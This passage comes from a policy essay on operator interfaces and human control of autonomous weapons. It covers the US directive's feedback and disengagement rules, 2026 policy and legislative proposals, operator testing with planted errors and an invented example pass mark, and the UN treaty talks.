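| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |

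The 2023 directive doesn't define "transparent". In ordinary usage, an operator can understand transparent feedback at once and can follow traceable feedback back to its source. The Vincennes crew could easily read the label "F-14", but a traceable label would have let them follow it back to a single stray reply. If the directive uses the words in this sense, replacing "traceable" with "transparent" helps an operator in a hurry but drops the link to the source, which the operator may need when in doubt.

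The directive kept the idea of tracing elsewhere. It requires a weapon's technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", and one of the department's principles for AI is that it be "traceable". But the relevant personnel could be engineers or investigators who study the records afterward, rather than operators.

The Department of Defense's 2012 clause on lost communications may matter less than it seems, because a semi-autonomous weapon that started to choose its own targets when the link dropped would be an autonomous weapon system and would normally need senior officials' approval. Still, the old clause gave engineers a direct design requirement.

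### Breaking off or asking

If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended, the directive requires it to end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. For example, a drone sent to attack tanks near a bridge between 3:00 and 5:30 might find a tank at 5:25 that is 300 meters outside its assigned area. It can return without attacking, or send the operator a picture and ask whether to attack.

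Because the drone needs the input "before continuing", it can't attack if nobody answers, whether the operator is busy or an enemy is jamming the link. Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, fires unless the operator intervenes.

When a drone finds a target outside its permitted area, a prompt that reads "Continue?" invites a reflexive yes. A better prompt would state the limit and the consequence of approving, such as "Tank is 300 m outside your area. Approving extends the area." The operator also needs to see what the larger area would include, since the original boundary may have been drawn to keep the drone away from a village.

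Like any setting, the rule covers only limits the machine can measure. The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and it explicitly rejects the reading that a weapon should be made safe by "never engaging targets".

### Who checks the interface

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapon systems before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Only the criteria for the second review mention the operator interface. In the first, the officials check whether the design has the "necessary capabilities" for human judgment, a requirement that a team could meet on paper without building a screen. This fits Hawley's complaint that testing happens too late.

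Many weapons are exempt from both reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, such as missile attacks. Patriot, Phalanx and Aegis seem to fit the second description. Their interfaces still have to meet the three requirements, but senior officials don't verify that they do, even though crews using Patriot and Aegis have repeatedly shot down friendly or civilian aircraft.

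The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't apply to much of the software that recommends targets. An officer who approves 80 nominations an hour on a Maven screen may therefore be using an interface that none of the three requirements covers. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research center CSIS, argues that the department should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. This seems right for interfaces at least, because a misleading target queue can lead an officer to kill the wrong people, just as a misleading launch console can.

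### The overdue update

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. As of early December 2026, no updated directive was public, though the department may have finished one without releasing it. Until one appears, the 2023 wording is the only public guide, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the interface requirements will change.

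The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed", but it doesn't mention operator interfaces. The requirement overlaps with those for status feedback and deactivation, but it doesn't cover whether the operator understands what the system is about to do. The memorandum also set a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing AI for national security, which could matter more for interfaces than additional policy language.

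Michael Horowitz, who ran the 2023 update and later co-wrote the automation-bias surveys, was not very worried. He told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons and that the current text can accommodate new technology. The directive permits autonomous weapon systems as long as they allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it does not require a human in the loop. However, a Defense Department official told the same outlet that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

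### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The US military's doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedures for deciding what to attack, may affect operators sooner. The military revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

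This changes the operator's job from approving to vetoing, with the same difficulties of time and attention that Patriot crews have faced. The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't itself authorize a weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human control, as CNews reports, and calls for clear ethical guidelines, though it doesn't provide them. The department told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". Both statements could be true today, but a department that expects to need monitoring screens should be testing them now.

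### What Congress might require

Congress could write more specific requirements into law. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the 2027 defense bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would also require weapons to allow supervision, let operators intervene or stop them, include a fail-safe for manual control, supply adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets.

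The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which could be its most valuable provision for interface designers. Such a record might have shown whether other crews had mix-ups with the same type of steering system before the McCain's collision.

NOTUS points out that the draft doesn't specify what human judgment would look like. Senator Adam Schiff's more detailed text from June, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require real-time or near-real-time feedback on "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs". The Gettysburg's new shift lacked this kind of feedback.

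Schiff's bill would also bring back the clause on lost communications and extend it to autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft. A drone that lost its link could attack only targets an operator had already selected. This would remove one of the main military reasons for building such drones, their ability to keep finding new targets when the enemy jams the radio. Supporters may see that as the purpose of the clause, but the armed forces would surely oppose it.

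Three House members proposed a different safeguard in July. For the first five years, commanders would have to check AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). This is sensible because it supplies separate evidence. The main rule is weaker because it accepts "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so a person who only monitors the weapon would satisfy it. Missile defense would also be exempt.

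The House version of the defense bill is less detailed than the Senate's, but it would require guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would cover target queues, which the directive probably misses. Negotiators were still merging the two bills in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. If they drop the stricter language, it may return next year. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the Senate draft is largely based on, is in line to chair the committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

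### Testing whether people understand

The US military's human-engineering standard, MIL-STD-1472, is far more detailed than the directive. It covers the size and spacing of controls, the direction they should move, protection against accidental activation, and the colors of indicator lights, with flashing red reserved for emergencies. An inspector can check much of this against a drawing and would find, for example, a switch that a sleeve could knock. The check would not reveal whether an operator might believe the launchers are safe when they are about to fire.

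To find that out, testers have to watch people use the weapon. US law describes operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions, meant to show whether a weapon suits "typical military users". In 2024 the Defense Department issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and its digital and AI office published guidance on testing such systems together with the people who use them.

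The directive's own testing rules focus on the machine. After a software change, testers must identify any new "operating states" and, if the Pentagon's chief weapons tester directs it, test how the system behaves in each. An operating state is close to what interface researchers call a mode, but the rules don't mention checking whether the operator notices that the mode has changed.

Test operators should resemble the people who will use the weapon and have only the training that the service will actually provide. The gap between West Point cadets and the public in the aircraft-identification experiments suggests that the choice of operators can change the result a lot. The OFFSET commanders helped develop their own system, so they are a poor guide to what a new lieutenant would do.

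Tests of a weapon interface should reproduce the crew's workload in service, including boredom, radio chatter and a change of shift. A fresh crew that expects something to happen within half an hour will do better than one in the sixth hour of a quiet night.

**Planted errors.** If the software is always right during a test, a careful operator and one who approves everything get the same score. Testers therefore have to plant wrong labels, old data, missing targets and unexpected modes. They have to do this sparingly, because a crew that meets an error every five minutes will start looking for them. Rare errors are more realistic, but they make the test longer and more expensive.

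**Measures.** Asking operators whether they like a screen is cheap, and it reveals little about safety. The more useful numbers are:

- how many wrong targets they approve or fail to stop
- how long they take to notice a fault, counted from when it began and not from the first alarm
- how often their attempt to stop the weapon takes effect before it fires

Testers can also measure understanding directly by freezing the simulator, blanking the screens and asking the operator questions, a method Endsley developed in the 1980s. One such question, based on the directive's example, is "If you do nothing for the next 30 seconds, what will the weapon do?" The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready would probably have answered incorrectly.

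### An illustrative test

This example test, with invented numbers, is for a weapon that defends a base and fires unless its crew stops it. Thirty-one ordinary crews each work one six-hour shift in a simulator.

| What each crew faces | What testers record | Pass mark for all crews together |
|---|---|---|
| Four friendly aircraft that the software labels hostile | Aircraft the crew fails to protect before launch | No more than 2 of 124 |
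| Four real missiles, correctly labeled | Missiles the crew wrongly stops the weapon from attacking | No more than 2 of 124 |
| A friend-or-foe receiver that freezes and keeps showing old replies | Time until someone reports the fault | All 31 crews within two minutes |
| A change of firing mode during the shift handover | Answer to "What will the weapon do if you do nothing?" | All 31 crews correct |

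The test includes real missiles so that a crew can't pass by stopping everything. The limit is 2 failures in 124 attempts because crews that failed to protect 5 percent of mislabeled aircraft would stay within it just under 5 percent of the time. A pass therefore gives about 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below 5 percent. For the last two rows, 31 successes out of 31 give the same confidence that at least 91 percent of crews would succeed.

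Good systems could often miss these pass marks. If the true failure rate for mislabeled aircraft were 2 percent, the system would fail that part of the test almost half the time. The calculation also treats the four aircraft each crew sees as independent, although a crew that misunderstands the screen may get all four wrong. Testing more crews with fewer mislabeled aircraft each would be better but more expensive.

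Even so, passing might not be enough. If the software mislabeled one in 1,000 of the 41,000 coalition flights in the 2003 Iraq campaign, that would be 41 aircraft. Crews who failed to protect 5 percent of them would let the weapon attack two, as many as Patriot crews destroyed in that campaign. To show a failure rate below 1 percent with the same confidence, crews would have to protect 299 mislabeled aircraft without a failure. The right pass mark depends on how crowded the sky will be, so a weapon that passed for one theater might need a new test for another.

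The directive requires retesting after changes to check that "critical safety features" still work. It is unclear whether a screen counts as one, and repeating a test with 31 crews would be impractical if the software changed every month. A smaller test after each update and the full test once a year might be a workable compromise.

But pressure to reduce testing is growing. Liang reports that the department's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its independent testing office by two-thirds. A September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. A redesigned approval screen should count as a material change, though a program office under time pressure might decide otherwise. Under the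 memo, buying a system still counts as a success only if operators can use it "lawfully and safely".

### Judgment, control or command

Governments disagree about what this testing should ensure. The United States prefers "human judgment", the term it defended in its 2018 paper. On this view, a commander who decides carefully in advance may exercise better judgment than a sailor with ten seconds to press a button. But "appropriate levels" of judgment lacks a clear definition, as Liang notes, and without one it is hard to see how an interface could fail a test for it.

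The International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many states want rules that guarantee human control, which they often call "meaningful human control". They argue that people must be able to predict and limit what a weapon does, because the law requires people to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that people can't meaningfully control and all autonomous weapons that target people, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). "Meaningful" is no more exact than "appropriate", but it implies that some kinds of control don't count, such as approving strikes reflexively.

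"Meaningful human command" shifts attention further up the chain of command. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, used the phrase in a 2023 paper that compared orders to autonomous weapons with the advance directives that patients write for their doctors. Commanders would state beforehand, after proper deliberation, what a weapon may do when events move too fast for anyone to intervene. This approach suits weapons that lose contact, but like settings, the orders can't cover situations that nobody foresaw.

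Patriot in automatic mode shows how the three ideas differ. The main issue under "judgment" is whether a commander had good reason to choose that mode with so many friendly aircraft in the area. Under "control", it is whether the crew could understand and stop a particular shot in time. Under "command", it is whether the orders allowed for returning aircraft and false tracks.

The main dispute is whether a good decision made in advance can replace the ability to intervene later. It may have to in defending against missiles that arrive in seconds, but the case is much weaker for a drone that searches a valley all night, because a lot can change between the order and the attack.

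Puscas concluded in a study for UNIDIR that interfaces can't secure human control by themselves. A treaty that required only clear screens and a stop button would leave out the limits on targets, places and duration that make a weapon's behavior predictable. Those limits aren't enough by themselves either, because a crew with a faulty screen may believe it is keeping to them when it isn't.

### The UN talks

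The UN talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be legally binding.

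The conference closed on November 21 with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate one. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

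Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters, that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Under the convention's consensus rule, one country can block a decision. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations. A treaty made outside the convention could be reached faster, but would probably leave out the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

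The convention has set measurable technical standards before. Its 1996 rules on mines require anti-personnel mines to give common detectors a signal at least as strong as that from eight grams of iron. Where the rules require mines to self-destruct, no more than one in ten may fail to do so within 30 days. A protocol on autonomous weapons could likewise require states to test operators with planted errors and keep failures within a stated limit. Compliance would be much harder to check than it is for mines, because a government could change a console's software after an inspection.
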